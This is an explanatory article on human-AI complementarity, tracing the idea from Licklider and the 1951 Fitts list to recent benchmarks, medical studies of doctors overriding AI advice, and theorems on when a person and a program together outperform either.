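# Human-AI complementarity and who decides

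## The idea of people and machines as partners

Human-AI complementarity is the view that people and artificial intelligence (AI) will continue to have different strengths, that they work best as partners, and that people should set the direction. Hospitals, schools and public agencies often use AI this way. A program supplies a prediction or recommendation, and a doctor, teacher or official makes the decision and is accountable for it. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Two early texts on it, from 1951 and 1960, already contain doubts about how long the partnership would last.

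### Licklider's symbiosis

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described the partnership in detail in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), when computers could only work through problems that someone had fully formulated in advance. He illustrated the difficulty with a commander who wants a computer's help directing a battle. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, long after the battle is over. Licklider wanted a machine that people could think with while they were still formulating the problem. He took the word symbiosis from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other.

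Licklider's evidence that a machine partner would help was modest. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. On those figures, a machine that did all the clerical work would have left him time for nearly seven times as much thinking. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical. His admission that he had chosen questions largely by whether the clerical work was feasible is perhaps more telling.

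Licklider therefore proposed that people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results, and step in when something very improbable happened. Machines would do the routine work that fills the time between decisions, such as turning hypotheses into models, testing the models against data, running simulations and drawing graphs. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but only in a secondary role.

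He also distinguished this arrangement from the large automated systems of the 1950s. In those systems, he observed, the remaining human operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had tried and failed to automate. He did not count them as partners, because a better machine would replace them.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and machines to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". But he claimed that the interim would be fairly long. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis, which left 15 years to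 use it, and added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He qualified even the human role of setting goals, which people would fill "at least in the early years".

### The Fitts list and Jordan's objection

Nine years earlier, a group of ten psychologists had faced a more practical version of the same problem. The Air Navigation Development Board in Washington wanted a long-range research plan for air traffic control, so Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) had to consider which jobs should go to pilots and controllers and which to equipment. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, they compared people and machines ability by ability. Engineers now call this comparison the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

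| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
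| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries rested on experiments, and the group acknowledged that others rested on informed opinion. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. People recognise their own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust. An experienced controller can handle an emergency that is not quite like any earlier one. The entries also covered human limitations. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft once they could see their instruments.

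The Fitts list compared people with "present-day machines", and the group warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. The warning was justified, because machines have since overtaken people on some of the list's entries. De Winter and Dodou (2011) accept this in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, but they defend the list as a good approximation of how engineers divide work. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

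A year after that, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked the comparison itself. He granted, as de Winter and Dodou report, that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but he objected to what happens when engineers use them. To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once that description is exact enough, someone can build a machine to match it, and the machine will usually do the work better. Engineers who make the comparison therefore keep concluding that they should "design the man out of the system". Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary and fit them together, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

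Fitts himself reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs some function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build that model. A function that only people can perform would then reflect a gap in psychologists' understanding, and such gaps tend to close. De Winter and Dodou call this paradox fallacious because, they argue, Fitts's list credits people with abilities that no one can describe mechanically. One of their examples is inductive reasoning, but by their own account computers have since acquired it in the form of machine learning.

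Jordan's alternative still relies partly on comparing people with machines, since "flexible" and "consistent" are terms of comparison. De Winter and Dodou treat his contrast as a reduced form of the Fitts list. They also complain that theories of complementarity give designers no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular job. Dekker and Woods (2002) moved further than Jordan from such comparisons. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so lists of who does what miss its real effects. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together. This is sensible design advice, but it leaves open whether the person in the finished system adds anything, which only a comparison of results with and without that person can show.

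### Three claims in one

Whether a person adds anything is a separate question from whether that person decides. Cummings (2014) argues in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that the scales engineers use to describe degrees of automation mainly address who has authority over the final decision, and much less how person and computer collaborate. The complementarity view combines the two questions and adds a moral one, so it makes three claims.

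The idea of people and machines as partners can involve three claims. The first is that people remain useful, meaning that work goes better with them than without them. This can be tested by measuring results task by task. The second is that people remain in control, meaning that their choices determine what happens. Testing this requires looking at who can change an outcome and how often they do. The third is that people ought to remain in control. Facts about performance are relevant to this claim, but settling it also requires a view about what makes authority legitimate or valuable.

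Examples from driving show that being useful, being in control and having the right to decide are different things. A delivery driver may work for an employer whose software fixes the addresses, their order and the route. The parcels would not arrive without the driver, who parks, climbs the stairs and finds the right door, but the driver has no control over the round, and one can reasonably think the employer is entitled to plan it. A tired car owner who switches off a driving system that drives better than she does is in control, but she makes the journey less safe, and other people on the road have good reason to wish she had left the system on. A passenger in a driverless taxi might ask for her sister's house and end up at a shopping centre because the operator has redirected the car. She added nothing to the driving and did not control where the car went, but the destination was still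 hers to choose.

The 1951 psychologists had separated usefulness from control in this way. They expected people to have intensive duties in air traffic control "for a good many years to come". But they also concluded that people make poor monitors, because long inactive watches leave them bored and inattentive, and they proposed that machines should generally monitor people. Their example was equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The controller would stay busy and valuable but would have no say on that point. People can therefore be useful in a system without being in charge of it, and neither their usefulness nor their control establishes by itself what their role should be.

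### Augmentation, synergy and authority

Two terms make the claims precise enough to test. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that a person with AI does better than either alone.

Suppose a doctor classifies 100 photographs of skin lesions and gets 80 right, while a program alone gets 90 right. If the doctor looks at the program's answers and then gets 86 right, that is augmentation without synergy, because the doctor has improved but the program alone would have made fewer mistakes. If the doctor gets 93 right, the pair shows synergy. To do this, the doctor has to recognize when the program is wrong, for instance by correcting five of its ten mistakes while wrongly overruling only two of its 90 right answers.

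Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}, where L is the error of each over the same set of cases. With 93 right answers, the team's error is 7, which is below both 20 and 10. With 86, it is 14, which is above 10, so the condition fails. Like many researchers in the field, Ferrario and colleagues call a pair that meets the condition "complementary". "Synergy" is safer because it cannot be confused with the broader view about lasting partnership.

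The condition is relative, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that meeting it can guarantee little. If a doctor alone diagnoses 40 of 100 patients correctly and a program alone diagnoses 45, the pair would show synergy at 50, with half the patients still misdiagnosed. The pair can also do better overall while making more mistakes for one group of patients. The condition leaves out the time and effort the gain required, and nobody can check it until the right answers are known. Even so, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that empirical studies typically fail to find synergy.

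Economists use *complement* in a different sense. AI complements labour if more AI raises the value of an extra hour of work, and it is a *substitute* if more AI lowers that value. Suppose a translator produces two pages an hour at $10 a page, so an hour is worth $20. With AI drafts to correct, the translator produces six. If the price holds, the hour is now worth $60, and AI has acted as a complement. If the spread of AI translation pushes the price down to $3, the hour is worth $18, and AI has acted as a substitute. The translator can earn less per hour in this way even when the corrected pages are better than anything the translator or the program would produce alone.

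The claim that people remain in control is about *real authority*, which is actual influence over the outcome, rather than *formal authority*, which is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority takes information, time and the ability to refuse. A bank's rules may name a loan officer as the person who decides. But if that officer has to get through 400 applications in an eight-hour day, each one gets 72 seconds, and if the screen shows little beyond a program's recommendation, the officer will have few grounds for rejecting it. The officer then has full formal authority but very little real authority. Most of the influence comes from the program's recommendations, and so belongs to whoever designed and configured the program.

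Fitts and colleagues were aware of the problem, though they did not use these terms. They wrote that the best-informed person is the best person to decide, other things being equal, and that a controller cannot take over intelligently in an emergency without first having understood the traffic picture for a short time. They also warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, which makes the pilot less able to refuse the machine's help. Having enough time to decide matters just as much. On the ten-level scale of automation that Cummings reproduces, level six gives a person a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out, and the formal right is the same whether that time is two seconds or two hours.

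## What machines can do that people cannot, and what people still add

A veto is useful only to someone who has a reason to use it. A doctor might reject a program's recommendation because she reads scans better than the program does, because the patient told her something that is not in the file, or because the patient has refused the treatment and the law leaves that choice to the patient. These reasons come from three kinds of difference between people and machines. *Capability* is how well a person or machine does a task given the same material. *Information* is what one of them knows and the other does not. *Standing* is a recognised status, such as being a citizen, patient, parent or accountable official, which gives a person's decision an effect nobody else's has.

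Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers already use differences in capability and information to explain why people and programs make different errors. Standing bears on who should decide, and a person can have it without being good at the task. It does not help explain those errors, because a patient's consent does not make a diagnosis more accurate.

### Speed, memory and breadth

A trained AI model is a computer file, so its owner can run many copies at once, each with everything the original learned. A hospital that needs another radiologist, by contrast, has to wait for someone to finish years of training. Copying spreads a model's faults as well as its skills, so one mistake can turn up in every hospital that uses the model.

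In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how far these advantages go in theoretical physics. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A leading expert in the right subject would need about a day or less for a typical problem, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. They gave the problems, without hints, to AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and programming. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

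One problem required adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. A physicist who had helped to publish the original needed about a day to do this, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have taken several. Astra solved the problem correctly, but two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the kind of mistake an expert would notice. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

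This ability is recent. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues) reported that most of its research-level problems were unsolved.

However, Chandra and colleagues tested only a late stage of research. Before there is an answer to check, a physicist has to find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. A faulty argument can also produce a correct number, so *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 physics problems, tests derivations. The remaining failures on it include missing arguments as well as bad algebra.

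### Moravec's paradox and easy questions

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but struggled with the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have made animals so good at seeing and moving that people do not notice how much work it takes. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people find it hard because they are not well adapted to it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Another explanation is that machines have less material to learn physical skills from, since people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but have rarely recorded what their fingers feel when they tie a shoelace.

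Recent vision tests partly fit the paradox. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but the researchers estimated that these models would get all four versions right four times each 86 per cent of the time on average. Some of that drop is expected, because a model has to get 16 answers right instead of one.

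Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Most of these involved misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision.

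The human results do not support the conclusion that people are more reliable than machines on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each group to four people, who worked with pen and paper. Of their answers, 91 per cent were right, but all four people were right on only 63 per cent of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, would answer correctly four times out of four on 97.5 per cent of the full set. The comparison is inexact because the human figure comes from four different people, not one person asked four times. Still, the selection of questions favoured the people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved.

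The better evidence for partnership is that people and models fail on different things, so they at least have something to gain from working together. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The researchers had chosen the questions to make models fail, so everyday questions might show a weaker pattern.

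A second model would not always provide the same benefit, because models can share errors. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three. A person might catch such an error, but would have difficulty knowing where to look. When a strong model failed in a group, it usually failed just one of the four versions, so someone who had seen it answer the other three correctly would have had little reason to suspect the fourth.

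People had a much clearer lead in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the faces or separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent on its 85 questions, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6 per cent. Those results date from July 2026 and come from models older than the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam*. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions designed to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models' vision. But the gap is closing quickly on at least some tasks. On Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 74 per cent for vision and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31 per cent in version 5.1 to 62 in version 5.2.

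All of these tests use pictures on a screen, so they cover only the perception half of Moravec's paradox. They give no direct evidence about whether a robot can button a coat or turn a patient over in bed. Perception errors are more serious in manual work, because a robot that misjudges where a glass is may break it, while a program that miscounts mugs can try again.

### Abilities that only people were supposed to have

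Machines now have many abilities that people once thought would remain uniquely human. The 1951 list rated people above machines in long-term memory and inductive reasoning, for example, and machines now do very well at both. A recent prediction about games proved wrong much faster.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the organisers expected people to remain more efficient than machines, which might solve a game but need far more moves. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test launched. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9 per cent with added software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. In a run with that software, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. The result took a lot of computing, but the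 number of moves needed no longer separates people from machines on this test.

A computer can check the results of both the physics problems and the games, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce the successful ones. This probably helps explain why machines caught up. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of mugs in a picture is also easy to check. But it suggests that people will keep their advantage longer in abilities that are hard to score. Judgement, the vaguest entry on the 1951 list, is the obvious candidate. Researchers have recently tried to measure one form of it, often called research taste, which is the ability to tell which research is worth doing.

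Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The researchers scored AI-written proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all cases where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

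It is less clear how much better people are. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions, and the models had no discussion. On the forum LessWrong, a co-author of *TASTE* accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked to each other. The test also scores models on agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

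*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models from the literature available in 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the papers on expected chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings of all, which suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people had missed. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because researchers have usually discarded failed attempts before they publish, while the proposals were untested.

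Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from physics. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details a physicist would find dull, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They admit they cannot quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had developed ways to reduce ten measurable faults in language models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. Research taste therefore looks like a human strength mainly where success is hard to measure. In those areas it is also hardest to prove that people have it.

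### Information that nobody recorded

A person can improve a machine's decision without being more capable than the machine. A nurse may notice that a patient who usually jokes with her is quiet this morning. If nobody has recorded the change, even a program with far better medical judgement cannot take it into account. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in 1945 that a central planner can never collect all the useful knowledge in an economy, because much of it concerns particular times and places and is scattered among the people who are there.

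The one physics problem that no model solved in Chandra and colleagues' test is a small example of a person having information that the models lacked. The person who set it knew the equation behind a curve, while the models received only the curve and had to recover the equation. This advantage did not come from being better at physics, and another physicist who saw only the curve would have been in the same position as the models.

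Missing information may also partly explain why models that do very well on tests disappoint at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. An employee knows things that a written task leaves out, such as what the manager disliked about the last draft. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He attributes this to a lack of wisdom, which would make it a problem of capability. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a more capable assistant would notice that information was missing and ask for it.

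People can lose an advantage in information even if machines do not become any more capable. A nurse can type in what she noticed about a patient, or the hospital can install a camera. She is still useful as an observer, but once the program has her observation, it may interpret it better than she can. Machines can also have information that people lack. A program may have processed all 400 pages of a patient's file when the doctor had time to read only ten.

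Some knowledge is harder to transfer. An experienced mechanic may hear that an engine is wrong without being able to describe the sound. A patient may tell a doctor about heavy drinking only because it will not go into a database. Many details are not worth anyone's time to record, though that changes as recording gets easier. In other cases there is nothing yet to record. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may have no settled preference until she makes the choice.

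### Does standing last?

Even if a program could predict that patient's choice perfectly, the choice would still be hers. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious, competent patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Similarly, a citizen still has to cast her vote for it to count, even if a program can predict it.

Standing to decide is easy to confuse with a preference for human company. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) point out in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* that parents may choose to read bedtime stories themselves, and that patients often value the human touch of doctors and nurses even when AI could diagnose them as well or better. These preferences matter, but they may change as people get used to machines. Even if a child came to prefer the machine's stories, the parent would still have the standing to decide when the child goes to bed.

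There is a good argument that people's standing to decide, unlike their advantages in capability and information, does not erode as machines improve. People do not get it by outperforming others, so they do not lose it when outperformed. Parents keep custody of their children even if another couple is wiser, and political scientists get one vote each, like everyone else. If another person's greater skill does not transfer the right to decide, a machine's should not either.

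The argument works less well for officials and professionals. The law requires a doctor's signature on a prescription largely because doctors know more about medicines than other people. If programs prescribed much more safely than doctors, that reason would weaken. Someone would still have to answer for mistakes, and a doctor can lose a licence or be taken to court. But the law could place that responsibility on the hospital or the program's developer instead.

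Even patients and parents have to meet some standard of competence. Courts can appoint guardians for adults who cannot make their own decisions, and can remove children from parents who endanger them. An adult who meets this minimum keeps the decision even if someone else would choose better. A better machine does not make any patient less competent, but it could change what people consider competent enough, much as very safe driverless cars might lead a government to demand more of human drivers.

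Legislatures can also create new kinds of legal standing. They have allowed companies to own property and to sue, and they could give AI systems some legal standing too. People would keep their own standing but share it with AI systems.

Better machines do not by themselves take away anyone's standing to decide, but they give people reasons to change who has it. The reasons for changing the authority of doctors, pilots and other experts are strongest, because that authority has always rested partly on skill. The reasons are much weaker for patients and voters, who never had to be the best judges to have a say.

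## When a person and a machine together beat both

A doctor with the final say may improve on a program's diagnoses or make them worse, depending mostly on the patients about whom she and the program disagree. If she tends to keep her own answer when it is right and switch to the program's when hers is wrong, the two together can be more accurate than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out exactly how good at this she has to be in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

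### Eight patterns

Campagner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows an injury. A person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, then makes a final decision. They give each case a three-digit code for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 101 case, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. The table lists all eight codes and how often each occurred in two of the medical studies they analysed.

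| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrongly overrode the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rightly overrode the AI | 202 | 954 |
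| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they agree on. Campagner and colleagues call this property *Agreement*, and it rules out codes 001 and 110. The final decisions can then differ from the AI's answers only where the person overrides the AI, that is, rejects its answer in favour of their own. Each 101 case adds a right decision and each 010 case removes one, so the team beats the AI only if

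Pr(101) > Pr(010).

This condition is *Human Correction*. Similarly, the final decisions can differ from the person's first answers only where the person switches to the AI's answer. Switching helps in 011 cases and hurts in 100 cases, so the team beats the person only if

Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, given Agreement, synergy occurs exactly when both Human Correction and *Algorithmic Correction* hold. If the AI is already more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

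In practice people sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Theorem 4 allows for this. Synergy occurs exactly when

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001) and

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The left-hand sides are the net gains from overriding and from switching. The right-hand side is the net loss from departing from answers the person and the AI agreed on. If such departures do more good than harm, the right-hand side is negative and synergy is easier to reach.

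Both theorems hold for any team, however it makes its decisions, because they only count the cases in which the final decision was better or worse than one partner's answer. For the same reason, they cannot explain why people override the AI at the wrong moments.

### Knee scans and bowel videos

In the knee study, radiologists read MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. They overrode it 440 times, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so Human Correction failed. They also abandoned a right answer they had shared with the AI 11 times, and a shared wrong answer once. Their final decisions included 46 fewer right answers than the AI's, out of 1,548. The radiologists scored 76 per cent alone and 77 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone scored 80 per cent. The AI's help therefore produced augmentation, since the radiologists did better with it than without it, but not synergy, since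 they still did worse than the AI.

The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. When they overrode the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. When they switched to its answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. Both conditions held, and the endoscopists scored 80 per cent with the AI, compared with 77 per cent for the endoscopists alone and 73 per cent for the AI alone.

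When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they kept 91 per cent of their right answers and 84 per cent of their wrong ones, so they were only slightly more willing to change their minds when they were wrong. The endoscopists kept 64 per cent of their right answers and 23 per cent of their wrong ones. They gave up right answers far more often than the radiologists did, but they still did better overall because they gave up wrong answers even more often.

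The radiologists also had more to gain, but they lacked a way to tell whether to keep their own answer or the AI's. In the knee study, at least one of the two was right in 95 per cent of cases, so a radiologist who always knew which to believe would have scored 95 per cent. In the colorectal study, that figure was only 87 per cent.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this perfect chooser as the standard that a team has to beat. A team that only picks between the two answers can at best match it, but a team that estimates quantities can beat it by blending the answers. If a person guesses that a repair will cost $90, a program guesses $110, and the true cost is $100, their average is exactly right. The ordinary standard is more useful for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, because the hospital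 can choose between doctors, the AI, and doctors with the AI, but a perfect chooser isn't available. Ferrario's standard is better for showing how much a team is still missing.

### The dominance trap

Synergy occurred in three of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
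| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflamed bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors did better with AI than without it in all seven studies. But in the first four, the only ones in which the AI was more accurate than unaided doctors, doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this the *dominance trap*. They suggest that when an AI is strong, people can become less involved, rely on it too much and stop catching its mistakes.

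The counts do not fit that explanation. When doctors in those four studies disagreed with the AI, they kept roughly 85 to 91 per cent of their right answers, so they rarely gave up a correct diagnosis because of it. But they also kept 59 to 84 per cent of their wrong answers, and in all four studies they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI.

A better explanation is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer disagreements in which they are right. In the bleeding study, the AI was right in 1,025 disagreements and the doctors in 485, or about 2.1 to 1. To make more right overrides than wrong ones, the doctors had to keep their right answers at more than 2.1 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones, but they did so at only 1.3 times the rate. The doctors in the colitis study were even less selective, at 1.2 times, yet they achieved synergy because they were right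 in more of the disagreements than the AI was. So a strong AI can prevent synergy even if it doesn't change how carefully people think. It may change that too, but finding out would require giving the same doctors better and worse AIs.

As a remedy, Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing people down, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But all seven studies already did this, and it may have made some doctors stick to their first answer. The doctors in the four failures mostly needed to accept the AI's advice more often, or at least to reject it in different cases.

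People can achieve synergy with an AI even when they often reject its good advice. In the colitis study, doctors who were wrong rejected the AI's right answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times. They still achieved synergy because they also rejected 494 of the AI's wrong answers.

The spinal study had the largest gain, nine percentage points, even though the doctors sometimes changed answers that they and the AI had agreed on. They abandoned 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a net loss of six. But right overrides exceeded wrong ones by 36, so the final decisions still included 30 more right answers than the AI's. This study was the smallest of the seven, with only 288 decisions. The AI was real in the spinal and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five, so most of these figures are weak evidence of how accurate medical programs are.

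### Why no formula is safe

If doctors are poor at choosing between their own answers and an AI's, a hospital might use a formula instead. Suppose the doctor and the program each give a probability that the patient is ill, and both are *calibrated*, meaning that of the patients each one gives an 80 per cent chance of illness, 80 per cent are ill. The hospital could average the two probabilities or use the more confident of the two.

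In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a limit on every fixed rule that turns a person's and a machine's calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If a rule is never to do worse than the less accurate partner, whatever the circumstances, it has to follow the same partner practically every time, so any rule that really combines the two will sometimes do worse than both.

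An example built with the method of their proof shows how this can happen. The hospital has 22 patients and diagnoses illness whenever the average probability is above 50 per cent.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Program's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 healthy | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| 8 ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 ill | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 healthy | 33% | 80% | 57% |
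| 8 ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 ill | 33% | 100% | 67% |

Both partners are calibrated. The doctor says 80 per cent for ten patients, of whom eight are ill, and 33 per cent for three patients, of whom one is ill. When she says 100 per cent, she is always right. The same is true of the program. On their own, the doctor and the program each misdiagnose three patients. Averaging their estimates leads to four misdiagnoses, because all four healthy patients are classed as ill. Following the more confident partner produces the same four mistakes.

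However, calibration applies to each partner separately. The doctor's 80 per cent is accurate across all the patients to whom she gives it, but whenever she gives 80 per cent and the program gives 33, the patient is healthy. The same could happen if she were 95 per cent confident, because the few patients she is wrong about may be the ones for whom her estimate and the program's differ.

Peng and colleagues find one exception, a form of collaboration that is always safe. One partner makes all the decisions, and the other steps in only when certain that an answer is wrong. This is safe because a calibrated partner that is completely certain is, by definition, right. For example, if a program diagnosed appendicitis in a patient who had their appendix removed ten years ago, the doctor would cancel the operation. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after an example the psychologist Paul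 Meehl discussed in 1954. Someone's habits may predict very well that he will go to the cinema tonight, but not if he has just broken his leg.

This is a modest role for a person, and its safety depends on how often the person is right when they feel certain. A doctor who is wrong about even one in twenty of the patients she feels certain about is not calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

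The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that combining a person and an AI usually fails. A formula that does badly with the 22 patients above may do well at a real hospital. The rules it covers use only the two probabilities, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a program can look at the scan again. Peng and colleagues add that the result may not extend to questions with more than two possible answers. It also does not hold when predictions are scored by the squared error of a probability, because the average of the two probabilities then never does worse than the worse partner.

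Combining judgments can work when the partners make independent mistakes. If three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. But a doctor and a program often look at the same scan, so nobody can guarantee that their mistakes are independent. A record of how both partners did on the same past cases can also make the combination work. A hospital with such records for the 22 patients would soon notice that "80 and 33" means healthy, and could change its formula.

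### Errors that overlap

How much a person and a machine can gain by working together depends on how often they are wrong about the same cases. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, a program diagnoses 90 correctly, and a perfect chooser always picks the right diagnosis when at least one of them has it. If the doctor is wrong about all ten patients the program misdiagnoses, the chooser gets 90 right, the same as the program alone. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about two patients on average, so the chooser will average 98 right. If they are never both wrong about the same patient, the chooser gets all 100 right.

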